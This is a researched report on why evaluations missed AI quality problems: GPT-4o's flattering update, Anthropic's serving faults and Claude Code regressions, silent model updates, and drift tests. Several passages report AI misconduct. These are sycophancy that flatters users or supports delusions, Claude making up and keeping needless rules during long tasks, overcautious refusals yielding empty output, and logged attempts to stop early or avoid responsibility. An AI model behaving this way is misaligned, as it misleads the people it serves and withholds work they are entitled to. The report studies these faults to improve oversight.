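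These studies don't explain why HH beat its predecessor, since both were already flattering. The update contained other improvements, and an A/B test measures the net effect of everything in it. Real users also talk about their own hopes and quarrels, and may welcome flattery more there than in a task about investing. With enough users, an A/B test will detect an effect too small to show up in an experiment with 50 people per group.

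### What ratings do catch

Ratings can still reveal many faults. People know when an answer is in the wrong language, when the model refuses a harmless request or when its code doesn't run. Staff at one company can't cover the range of languages, jobs and problems that users bring, so without ratings a developer would depend more on its own employees' taste.

Users complained about HH as soon as it reached everybody, and their feedback was among the signals that led OpenAI to reverse the update. One user tested HH by asking whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and it replied that the idea "has potential". The written complaints were more useful than the earlier scores because they described the problem. A developer can get some of this kind of feedback before a full release by inviting written comments in its A/B test and having people read them, especially those from users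 who preferred the old version.

Whether users notice sycophancy depends on how they are asked. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. According to PsyPost, they concluded that people prefer sycophantic AI but don't notice the sycophancy. But in a study for *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people who were asked directly rated chatbots built to be highly sycophantic 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than restrained ones. A developer should therefore ask test users whether the assistant agreed too readily, as well as whether they liked the answer.

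Some users also notice sycophancy without being asked about it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines online discussions in which users complained that they couldn't trust ChatGPT's opinion of their work, or worried that its constant approval might lead people to cut off friends and family. Others liked the approval, and many used ChatGPT as a kind of therapy. People who post about sycophancy are not a random sample of users, so their posts are more useful for finding the problem than for measuring how common it is.

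A developer can use ratings safely by letting a sharp fall stop a release but never treating a rise as sufficient reason to launch. This rule would have removed OpenAI's main argument for launching HH. But it would also block a good repair, because a less sycophantic model tends to score lower. To avoid this, the developer could decide in advance how large a fall it will accept if the tests for sycophancy improve, and check that the lost approval comes from conversations where the old model was too agreeable.

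### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is a sycophancy test that can block a launch. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic developed a sycophancy test in 2022 and that OpenAI was still working on its own when HH came out. In one common design, the tester asks the same question with and without a remark such as "I think the answer is X", where X is wrong, and counts how often the remark changes a right answer to X. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) used this method, which separates giving in to the user from not knowing the answer.

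Such a test would miss much of what was wrong with HH. There is no correct reply to somebody who is angry with their sister, so a tester has to use methods like the two-sided quarrel, or human judges. A model that flatters only certain users, as in the 2024 experiments, could pass all of these checks. To keep the fault from growing with each update, the test needs a fixed limit as well as a comparison with the previous version.

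Guardrail metrics extend the check to live use. During an A/B test, a classifier could count conversations in which the assistant encourages dependence or supports a delusion, and the developer could set a limit on any rise. OpenAI could not have done this in early 2025, because its investigators were looking for fraud, influence operations and child exploitation, and had not begun to search conversations for signs of distress. In the example above, with 100 harmed users per million in one group and 300 in the other, detecting the difference would take about 78,500 users per group by the usual formula, which a large service has. The hard parts are building a classifier that recognises the harm and deciding how closely a company should monitor people's most private conversations.

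Return visits can also be a warning. If daily use rises after an update and neither a new feature nor better answers seem to explain it, the developer could check who is coming back more often and what they talk about. A rise mainly among people who have very long sessions would be more suspicious than one spread across people with ordinary tasks.

To check for harm that develops slowly, a developer can keep a random group of users on the old version for months. Detecting an effect as large as the drop in social satisfaction in the three-week study takes only about 390 people per group. The length of the study is a bigger problem, because OpenAI was updating GPT-4o every two or three months, and people randomly assigned to a worse version would have to stay on it until the study ended. The comparison also has to include everyone first assigned to each group, because counting only people who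 still use the product leaves out those who gave up on it.

Delayed surveys could reveal effects that usage data don't show. In its first statement after the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring long-term satisfaction is better than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but the three-week study suggests that it may not be enough. People continued to feel good about the sycophantic chatbot throughout, and felt more understood as the weeks went by. A survey therefore has to cover the user's life as well as the product, for example by asking whether they still talk to friends about their problems.

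Surveys also need many replies when the harm is rare. The same 78,500 people per group would have to answer, so if one in ten replies, the developer has to ask 785,000 per group. Surveying only the vulnerable users, among whom the rate of harm rises from 5% to 15%, would take about 140 answers per group. But the developer would first have to identify those users, and some would not recognise or admit the harm.

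Of the remedies, giving expert testers a veto most directly addresses the April 2025 failure. OpenAI promised to block launches on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B results look good. Experts can notice faults that nobody has defined and that metrics therefore miss. But there are few of them, they test a model for only hours or days, and their own tastes affect their judgement. The Model Behavior team, for example, had spent years turning ChatGPT from a cautious assistant into a warm and friendly one. OpenAI's account doesn't include how many earlier updates had felt off to testers and then caused no trouble, so outsiders can't tell how reliable these concerns are. A developer could find out by having testers write down their concerns before they see the A/B results, then checking which ones proved right. A manager who overrules them should have to give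 the reason in writing.

Warning users is a popular remedy that leaves the model as it is. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic chatbot about a personal conflict. Some saw a banner saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their wish to use it again, but it did not make them significantly less sure that they were right or significantly more willing to repair the relationship. A developer that judged the warning by trust and return visits would wrongly conclude that it had worked.

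The other is to let users choose. OpenAI has offered several personalities, and adults have good reasons to want a friendlier or blunter assistant. But more than half of the people who tried three chatbots in the 2026 experiment picked the sycophantic one, so users who most want flattery may simply choose it again. The developer still has to decide how far the friendliest setting may go in agreeing with someone who is wrong or in danger.

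### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

Besides the new grounds for blocking a launch and the opt-in alpha, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline and A/B tests, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

There is good evidence that later models flatter less. Tom's Hardware's French news report *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* relays OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 cut sycophantic answers by more than two thirds. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. The non-profit laboratory Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol encouraged delusions and dependence less.

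OpenAI has also improved some of its tests. According to Tom's Hardware, it consulted 170 mental health professionals, then worked with more than 80 licensed experts on a new evaluation. The evaluation covers everyday relationship troubles, to keep the model from making them worse through automatic approval. OpenAI's replay study also counted replies that encouraged emotional reliance, a harm its release process used to leave out, but these replies still increased in GPT-5.4.

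It is much less clear whether OpenAI's decisions have changed. Neither Hill and Valentino-DeVries nor Tom's Hardware reports a launch that OpenAI stopped because its experts disliked a model's manner, or explains how much weight thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings now have in training. OpenAI has to act on its promise to overrule good A/B results only when a popular model feels wrong to its testers. It could show that it has kept this promise by publishing, with each update, what its testers objected to and how it responded.

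The commercial pressure that favoured HH has continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees. The accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

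## Why did evaluations and canaries miss the drops in Claude's quality?

OpenAI's checks let the flattering GPT-4o through because people liked it. When Claude got worse in August 2025, and again in March 2026, users complained, but Anthropic's tests showed almost nothing wrong. Most of the faults affected a small part of the traffic or appeared only under conditions the tests didn't cover. The faults came from serving code, settings and prompts, not the model weights. Anthropic published a detailed account of each episode.

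### Three serving faults in 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and each needs its own optimisations. It sells access directly and through two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), complaints began in early August, but the company couldn't tell them from the usual variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late that month.

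The oldest fault was a routing error. From August 5, the service sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of 1 million tokens. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, accidentally sent many more short requests to these long-context servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. The share peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted.

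Some users fared worse than these averages suggest because the routing was "sticky". Once a wrong server had answered a request, it would probably answer the follow-ups too. Suppose 1,000 users send 50 requests each and 0.8% of the requests, or 400, go to the wrong server. If the errors fell at random, about a third of the users would get a bad answer or two. With perfectly sticky routing, eight users would get only bad answers and the other 992 would see no problem. The real pattern was somewhere in between, and Anthropic received contradictory reports from people using the same model on the same day.

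On August 25 Anthropic introduced a second problem, a wrong setting on its TPU servers. The models occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. This affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2. Willison quotes an early status notice in which Anthropic said it had rolled back a change to its serving software after 56.5 hours of degraded answers from Opus 4.1. The dates suggest that this was the same fault. If so, Anthropic found the fault in Opus 4.1 within three days but left it in Sonnet 4 for another five.

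The hardest fault to find affected the choice of the next word. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and the serving software picks at random among the most likely ones. Anthropic used an approximate method to find these tokens quickly on TPUs. In December 2024 its engineers noticed that the top token sometimes vanished from the list, because steps of the calculation running at 16-bit and 32-bit precision ranked different tokens highest. They added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the precision problem and removed the workaround. This exposed a bug that the workaround had been hiding in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. The bug made the approximate method sometimes return completely wrong results at certain batch sizes.

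The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed it in Haiku 3.5 and rolled the change back there on September 4. User complaints about Opus 3 led to another rollback on September 12. Engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 but rolled the change back there too, then switched to the exact method.

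Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and speed measurements, and had sent changes to small canary groups first. It did not publish what it measured in those groups. A misrouted request still gets a fluent reply with no error code, so a canary that tracked only crashes and delays would not have detected the misrouting.

Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis by limiting how and when Anthropic's engineers could read conversations, especially those that users hadn't sent in as feedback. An engineer with a vague complaint often couldn't look at the exchange that went wrong, a serious handicap when a bug depends on what else the server was processing at that moment. The restriction is a good one, and users can still share a conversation by reporting a bad answer.

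### Three product changes in 2026

The 2026 faults were in Claude Code and two related products, not in the serving software. Anthropic says in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that it could immediately confirm its serving systems were sound. The monitoring it promised in 2025 may have been working, but it covered serving, the layer that had failed the previous time.

Anthropic's tests did detect the loss from lowering the default reasoning effort on March 4. Opus 4.6 at high effort sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, and tests showed that medium effort was slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. Anthropic accepted this tradeoff and announced the change in a dialog box. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team called the new setting a "sweet spot" for most users. After complaints from people who used the tool for long, difficult engineering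 work, Anthropic made the effort setting easier to see and change, but most people stayed on medium until the company restored the old default. Anthropic had misjudged the tradeoff, because a small average loss can be a large one for people doing that kind of work.

The bug of March 26 is a better example of a fault that tests could not detect. Claude Code sends the conversation so far with every request, and a cache of recently processed text reduces the computation this requires. After an idle hour the cache is gone, so the next message takes much more computation. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* relays an extreme case from Cherny, in which a user who returns to a session of 900,000 tokens would use a significant part of their usage allowance on one message.

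Anthropic tried to reduce that cost by clearing old reasoning once, but a bug cleared it on every later turn, leaving Claude with only the latest block. Claude could still see its edits but, increasingly, not why it had made them. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, the software discarded even the current turn's reasoning. Each deletion also meant that the stored conversation no longer matched the cache, which Anthropic believes is why people's usage limits drained so fast.

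The change passed human and automated code review, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by staff. Staff and public builds differed, and two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. One experiment, on message queueing, ran only on the company's internal traffic. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and also suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public build. Staff therefore need the same server settings as the public, as well as the same build.

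Anthropic called idle sessions a corner case. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, counted 11 such sessions open on his own computer and estimated that he did more of his prompting in old sessions than in new ones. He is a heavy user, but heavy users are an important part of the market for a coding tool. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause after the investigation began, and they fixed it on April 10. They later had Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it could see all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not.

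The prompt change of April 16 limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 4.7's wordiness made it better at hard problems, but several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality from the change. Anthropic shipped the instruction on the same day as Opus 4.7, so either the new model or the new prompt could have caused any difference users noticed.

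During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what effect each had (ablation) and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic immediately removed the instruction. When many evaluations are run, one will sometimes show a drop by chance, though this is less likely when two models show the same drop. Removing the line had almost no downside, so it was sensible even if the evidence was weak.

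The table sets the six faults side by side. The last column is a judgement from how each fault worked.

| Fault | Introduced | Reversed | Share affected | First signal | Check that should have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5, 2025; worse from August 29 | Fix from September 4, complete on September 18 | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests; 16% in the worst hour | User complaints | Test questions sent through the live service all day |
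| Corrupted output | August 25, 2025 | By September 2 | No figure; parts of Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 traffic | User complaints | A canary that counts out-of-place characters |
| Wrong choice of next word | August 25–26, 2025 | September 4 (Haiku 3.5); September 12 (Opus 3) | No figure; Haiku 3.5 and possibly others | Engineers saw it in Haiku 3.5; users reported Opus 3 | Comparing approximate and exact methods at live batch sizes |
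| Lower default effort | March 4, 2026 | April 7 | Most Claude Code users on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | User complaints | A gradual rollout, with results for hard tasks shown separately |
| Repeated deletion of reasoning | March 26, 2026 | April 10 | No figure; sessions once idle for over an hour | User complaints | A test that resumes an idle session on the public build; a canary that tracks cache use |
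| Limit on answer length | April 16, 2026 | April 20 | No figure; Claude Code on three models | A wider evaluation, after complaints | The same evaluation, before release |

### How the faults got past the tests

The main reason is that the test set-up differed from the public product. A benchmark run on a correctly configured server cannot detect a routing error, because the questions never go through the router. Automated tests of a coding agent usually begin with a fresh session, but the deletion bug appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour.

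Anthropic pointed out in 2025 that Claude's ability to recover from mistakes also hid faults. If a corrupted token breaks a line of code halfway through a task, Claude can run the program, see the error and repair the line, and the benchmark records a pass. A user with the same fault waits longer and uses more of their allowance. A developer that also records the number of steps, corrections and tokens per task would notice the difference even if the pass rate stayed the same.

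Small drops in quality are hard to detect because evaluation scores are noisy. By the usual sample-size formula, reliably detecting a fall from 70% to 67% in the share of coding tasks a model passes takes about 3,800 tasks per version, or fewer if both versions attempt the same tasks. Most coding benchmarks are much smaller than that.

Overlapping faults made the complaints hard to interpret. All three of the 2025 faults were active in the last days of August. In 2026 the lower effort setting and the deletion bug overlapped from March 26 to April 7, so users with long-idle sessions would still have seen Claude forget things after Anthropic restored the old setting. Engineers who undo one change and see no improvement can easily conclude that the change was harmless.

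Anthropic also made poor use of user complaints, which added to the delay. Complaints spiked on August 29, 2025, the day of the load balancing change, but nobody connected the two. In 2026, Anthropic's early messages implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, according to *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026). The full explanation came on April 23, about seven weeks after the first change, as Rajesh Jethwa, the technology chief of the consultancy Digiterre, pointed out to LeadDev.

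Some customers believe that Anthropic made the changes to save on computing. Anthropic denies it, and wrote in 2025 that it never reduces model quality because of demand or server load. Nolan quotes the company admitting a few months later that demand had stretched its infrastructure. As designed, all three changes of 2026 reduced the amount of text that Claude had to process or write. No public evidence shows that cost was the motive, and customers did complain about slow responses. But a developer with too few chips will keep finding reasons to make a model think or write less, so changes of this kind deserve the strictest tests.

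### What Anthropic promised to change

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic said it would build evaluations that better distinguish working set-ups from broken ones, run these evaluations continuously on the live service, and develop tools for investigating feedback without weakening privacy. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

In 2026 Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever the Claude Code prompt changes, to do further ablations of individual lines, and to apply instructions written for one model only to that model. Any change that might reduce intelligence will get more evaluations, a soak period and a gradual rollout. Anthropic also set up an account on X to explain product decisions.

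The gradual rollout is probably the most useful of these, because it gives engineers an unaffected group for comparison. The deletion bug caused extra cache misses, which a program can count exactly. If 5% of users had received the change first, their cache use could have revealed the bug within days, without anyone judging an answer. A soak period alone would have helped less with the length limit, because weeks of testing had already failed to detect the drop in quality.

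### Stella Laurenzo's session logs

In April 2026 Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, posted an analysis on GitHub arguing that Claude Code had become unfit for complex engineering. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* explains how reporters connected the GitHub account to her. The GitHub user benvanik (2026) published a full text with the same figures, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, which covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls between January 30 and April 1.

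The clearest finding is that Claude began to read less when editing. It read 6.6 files per edit until February 12 and 2.0 from March 8 to 23, and the share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%. A developer can calculate measures like these from logs without judging the quality of the code, so it could use them as guardrail metrics across all its users.

The analysis is much weaker on causes. It links the decline to March 5, when Claude Code began to hide the model's reasoning. Cherny replied that this only changed the display. Anthropic had also lowered the default effort a day earlier, so one set of logs isn't enough to separate the effects of the two changes. The estimate that Claude's reasoning had become 67% shorter by late February is also indirect, since it relies on the length of a signature stored with each block of reasoning.

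The logs appear to come from a single heavy user, who had lost most of the January records and was increasing their simultaneous sessions from 1–3 to 5–10 or more. Different work could change the number of files read per edit. Claude itself wrote the analysis. A script counted 173 attempts to stop early or avoid responsibility after March 8 and none before, but the user wrote the script in response to such incidents, so the zero is weak evidence.

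InfoQ wrote that the symptoms closely match the three causes Anthropic identified, but the dates fit less well. The logs end two weeks before the length limit was introduced and include only six days of the deletion bug. Reads per edit had already fallen from 6.3 in the week of February 2 to 2.8 in the week of February 16, before any of the three changes. Cherny named an earlier change, the February 9 release of Opus 4.6 with "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how long to reason. He said Anthropic had evaluated it carefully. The audit may therefore reflect a real effect of a change that Anthropic doesn't count among its faults, or only a change in one person's projects.

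Nolan reports that the security firm TrustedSec measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, based on defects, security problems and completed tasks. This can't be compared with Anthropic's 3%, because that figure covers only the length limit and Anthropic published none for the other two changes.

### Similar cases since

OpenAI had a similar problem with its coding assistant, Codex. In October 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) described a week-long investigation that began after public complaints, although neither staff use nor the main product metrics had shown a problem. The team found no single large fault. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a bug in how the software constrained the model's output made it switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. A growing share of sessions also used compaction, in which Codex summarises a nearly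 full conversation and starts again from the summary. Tests confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose, and OpenAI believed that new features like compaction had encouraged some of the shifts in behaviour.

OpenAI moved all its employees to the same set-up as the public and removed more than 60 feature flags, the switches that turn parts of the software on for only some users. It also linked feedback to the exact hardware that had produced the answer, which Anthropic's engineers could not easily do. The investigation still missed a fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by an outside developer named Fitch, traces it to a version released on October 1. Fitch reported the fault on January 8, 2026, and it was fixed the next day. Programs that Codex started did not receive the same environment settings as the user's own command line. According to Fitch, the fault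 appeared only in release builds, only on some people's machines, and without an error message. Having staff use the public build is less likely to reveal a fault that also depends on how customers have set up their own computers.

In July 2026, some multi-agent workflows got worse when OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol together with a new product, ChatGPT Work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it "didn't get everything quite right" with ChatGPT Work launch*, OpenAI also found that its most compute-intensive reasoning settings were too easy to select and were using up people's allowances. This was the opposite of Anthropic's problem in March. OpenAI identified the main complaints within about a day, and it has since adjusted the defaults.

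The next case was deliberate. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it secretly restricted some requests about language-model research to stop competitors from using Claude to build rival systems. Its terms already banned that use, but users couldn't tell why their answers had changed. Infobae's *"Claude no sabotea el trabajo", asegura un ejecutivo de Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company withdrew the hidden limits after two days and said it would tell users when it blocks or redirects a request. The episode was awkward for Anthropic, which had written in April that it never intentionally degrades its models.

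New complaints in November were about long machine-learning projects. Anthropic's Edwin Arbus denied that Claude sabotages such work and blamed part of the trouble on "excess caution", in which Claude makes up extra rules for itself during a long task and keeps following them after they stop being useful. This time the company had seen the problem in its own work, in both Fable 5 and Opus 5.5. Until it has a fix, it advises users to ask Claude to review the rules it has set itself and drop the ones it no longer needs.

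## How can users tell that the model behind a name has changed?

Users usually can't tell from the name. Someone whose Claude Code sessions got worse in March 2026 was using the same product and the same listed model as a month earlier. Unless the developer announces a change, a user has to compare the model's current answers with its past ones, and most people haven't saved enough answers to do that.

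### Snapshots, aliases and product names

Companies that build on a model through the API can usually choose between a snapshot and an alias. A snapshot is a fixed, dated version, such as OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06. An alias, such as gpt-4o, is a stable name that the provider can point at a new version. A company that uses the alias gets improvements and new faults automatically, while one that uses a snapshot keeps the same version until the provider retires it.

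Anthropic has also put dates in its model names, as in claude-sonnet-4-20250514. In 2025 its policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, so customers who used a dated snapshot had time to test the replacement before switching. Google offered aliases ending in "latest" that year and promised two weeks' notice by email before changing the model behind one. A snapshot keeps only the weights constant, so the faults in Anthropic's serving software in 2025 affected even customers who used one.

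People who use a chat app have less control and can learn little from the labels they see. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes an August 6 update that gave ChatGPT subscribers a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, while Codex and ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's product for longer tasks, kept the old one. The company had to call them the July and August versions to tell them apart.

The names remained unclear that autumn. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), GPT-6 arrived in the Chat tab on October 7. Most paying subscribers got GPT-6 Sol, people on the free plan and the cheaper Go plan got GPT-6 Luna from the next day, and the "Pro" reasoning option ran on GPT-6 Astra. Work and Codex had offered models called GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna since September 22, and the October release did not change those. On October 16 OpenAI made GPT-6 Pro faster and able to run several agents at once, but kept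 its name.

### Why two users of one name can get different models

Gradual rollouts and A/B tests both put different versions behind one name. In April 2025, for example, some people using GPT-4o got the flattering HH version while others kept its predecessor. Developers usually assign versions by user, so one person's assistant can change while a colleague's does not. If the two disagree about whether the model has got worse, each may be right about the version they have.

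Comparing accounts helps only a little. If 5% of users have the new version, ten accounts chosen at random have a 40% chance of including one that has it. Stored memories and personal instructions also make the same model answer differently in different accounts, so a fair comparison needs a new conversation with those features off.

Mixed traffic also makes a change harder to detect by testing. If only a share *s* of a tester's requests reaches the new version, any average difference shrinks to *s* times its full size, and the tester needs roughly 1/*s*² times as many answers to detect it. The tester would need about 39 times as many at 16%, the share of Sonnet 4 requests that Anthropic misrouted in the worst hour of August 2025, and more than 15,000 times as many at 0.8%, the share earlier that month. Sticky routing can prevent most testers from seeing the change at all.

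### The GPT-6 Luna update of October 29, 2026

OpenAI announces some small changes in detail. On October 29, 2026, it replaced GPT-6 Luna in ChatGPT with a new version of the same name, intended to give shorter answers and flatter users less. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* gives the example of dropping the "Excellent question!" that opened so many answers. The update went to Free and Go users and to people who aren't signed in. Plus and Pro subscribers get Luna only after they use up their GPT-6 message allowance, so they can start a conversation with one model and finish it with another.

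OpenAI also published an addendum to Luna's system card that compares the new version with the October 7 version. Infobae (2026) reports results from the addendum, including scores on HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health questions.

| Measure | October 7 version | October 29 version |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of HealthBench answers, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
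| HealthBench Hard (more difficult questions) | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

The answers became about 12% shorter and every health score fell. The new version also had a higher rate of factual errors than the previous one on all six of OpenAI's measures, but a lower rate than GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. OpenAI showed the error rates only in a chart.

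Chance could explain some of the smaller changes. The new version's mental health score has a standard error of about 0.97 points. If the old score is equally uncertain, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, and two equally good versions would differ by 3 points or more about one time in 40. But all the health scores and all the factual measures moved in the same direction, so chance is a poor explanation for the whole pattern. Shorter answers have room for fewer useful points, although the main HealthBench score already adjusts for length, so brevity shouldn't explain all of its fall.

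The addendum largely keeps the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o failure to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. The update's benefit is harder to check than its drawbacks, because OpenAI's announcement had no sample conversations and no comparative results on flattery, as the specialist site Mixed, cited by Infobae, noted. A free user deciding whether to trust a health answer would also have had to know that the addendum existed. On October 30 the ChatGPT release notes listed larger usage allowances for the previous day but not the Luna update. OpenAI also keeps a separate page, *Model Release Notes* (2026), and publishes its system cards on a third site.

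A model can improve while keeping the same name. In October 2025, OpenAI compared the August 15 and October 3 versions of GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI said its work on sensitive conversations had reduced answers that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%.

### What the 2023 study measured

In mid-2023 many people complained that GPT-4 had become worse. Peter Welinder, a vice-president at OpenAI, denied it and suggested that heavy users were noticing problems they had missed before. A few days later Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, the first well-known measurement of behavioural drift, a change over time in how a model answers the same requests. They gave the same prompts to the March and June versions of both GPT-4 and the cheaper GPT-3.5.

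"How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" (2023) is most often quoted for its test of whether GPT-4 could tell if each of 500 numbers was prime when prompted to think step by step. The March version was right 97.6% of the time and the June version 2.4%. But Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering "prime" or 0% by always answering "not prime", without doing any arithmetic. When they also tested composite numbers, they concluded that the March version nearly always guessed prime and the June version nearly always guessed composite.

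Chen and colleagues later repeated the test with 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. GPT-4 scored 84% in March and 51% in June, when giving the same answer every time would score 50%. The March score fits the criticism less well, since a model that was only guessing would not reach 84%. The researchers attributed part of the drop to the June version, which wrote out its reasoning less often when asked. A different prompt might therefore have restored much of the accuracy, and the test couldn't show whether the model had lost an ability or had stopped using it.

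A test of GPT-4's programming had a similar problem. The share of the model's answers that ran directly as code fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code and the researchers ran each reply unedited. A person copying the code from a chat window would hardly have noticed the change, but a program that passed the reply directly to another program would have stopped working. For some customers, a minor change in behaviour is therefore as bad as a loss of ability.

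*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) says this drop happened without any version change. That is true only for customers who used the alias. OpenAI offered the March and June versions as separate dated snapshots, which allowed Chen and colleagues to compare them.

### Rerunning a fixed set of prompts

The simplest way to detect a change is to write some prompts, save the answers, and run the same prompts again every day or week. This needs only ordinary access. The more replies testers can afford and check, the smaller the changes they can detect.

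Chishti and colleagues use this idea to build a release gate for deployers, the companies that put somebody else's model in their own products. The deployer first writes down what the product needs, such as valid JSON, a format that other programs can read. It groups its test prompts by the kind of damage a failure would do, runs each prompt several times, and scores each group separately. If any group scores below its limit, somebody has to review the update before the deployer adopts it. The deployer can then change its prompt, switch to a fallback or rework the product, and test again.

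The researchers tested seven Claude models by hand, using 25 prompts about authentication, data checking and structured output. They ran each prompt three to five times through Claude's web interface. Code for authentication and databases was stable across models, but structured output changed a good deal. Given a prompt with missing data, Haiku 3.5 produced JSON, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned empty JSON because of security concerns. Sonnet 4 sometimes wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra objects. Any of these differences could break a product that expects one exact format.

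Most of this evidence concerns moves between models with different names, where the customer already knows that something has changed. The only sign of a silent update was a database function that passed every test with Sonnet 4 one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. Chishti and colleagues suggest a hidden infrastructure change, but chance is at least as likely, because they also found that identical prompts could pass in one run and fail in another. They call the trial exploratory and did not test an automatic gate on live traffic.

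The limits also need more care than Chishti and colleagues give them in their example, which requires a pass rate above 95% for complex code and 100% correct formatting. If a group has eight prompts, each run five times, and the model's true pass rate is 98%, the gate will block an unchanged model about 19% of the time, because two failures in 40 replies are enough. A model that formats correctly 99% of the time would fail the 100% rule about a third of the time. Yet comparing 40 old replies with 40 new ones gives a good chance of detecting a fall from 95% only if the new rate is about 73% or lower. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their limits by intuition.

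A deployer can reduce false alarms by running the whole test set several times before any update, to learn how much the scores vary without one. The deployer also has to keep a snapshot available. Once the provider has moved the alias or changed the servers, a gate can't hold the update back, though it can still alert somebody or send requests to another model.

### Comparing whole samples of answers

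Checking whether each answer is right misses changes in style and wording. *Model Equality Testing*, by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin (2024), treats the question as a two-sample test, a check of whether two sets of answers could have come from the same source. The tester collects several answers to each prompt from a trusted copy of the model and several more from the service being tested, then uses a formula to compare the similarity of answers within each set with their similarity across the two sets.

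Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, which count as similar only if they match. The old model gives A 80% of the time and the new one gives it 40% of the time. Two old answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two new ones with probability 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, and an old and a new one with probability 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44. The formula adds the two similarities within sets and subtracts twice the similarity between them, which gives 0.68 + 0.52 − 0.88 = 0.32. For identical models, the result would differ from 0 only by chance. To account for this, the tester can shuffle the labels "old" and "new" many times and see how often a random split gives a difference at least as large as the real one. In practice, the answers are longer texts, and the test measures how much they overlap rather than whether they match exactly.

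The method detected a range of altered models with a median power of 77.4%, using about ten answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave different answers from Meta's published weights. If all 31 had used those weights, a test at the 5% level would have flagged one or two by chance.

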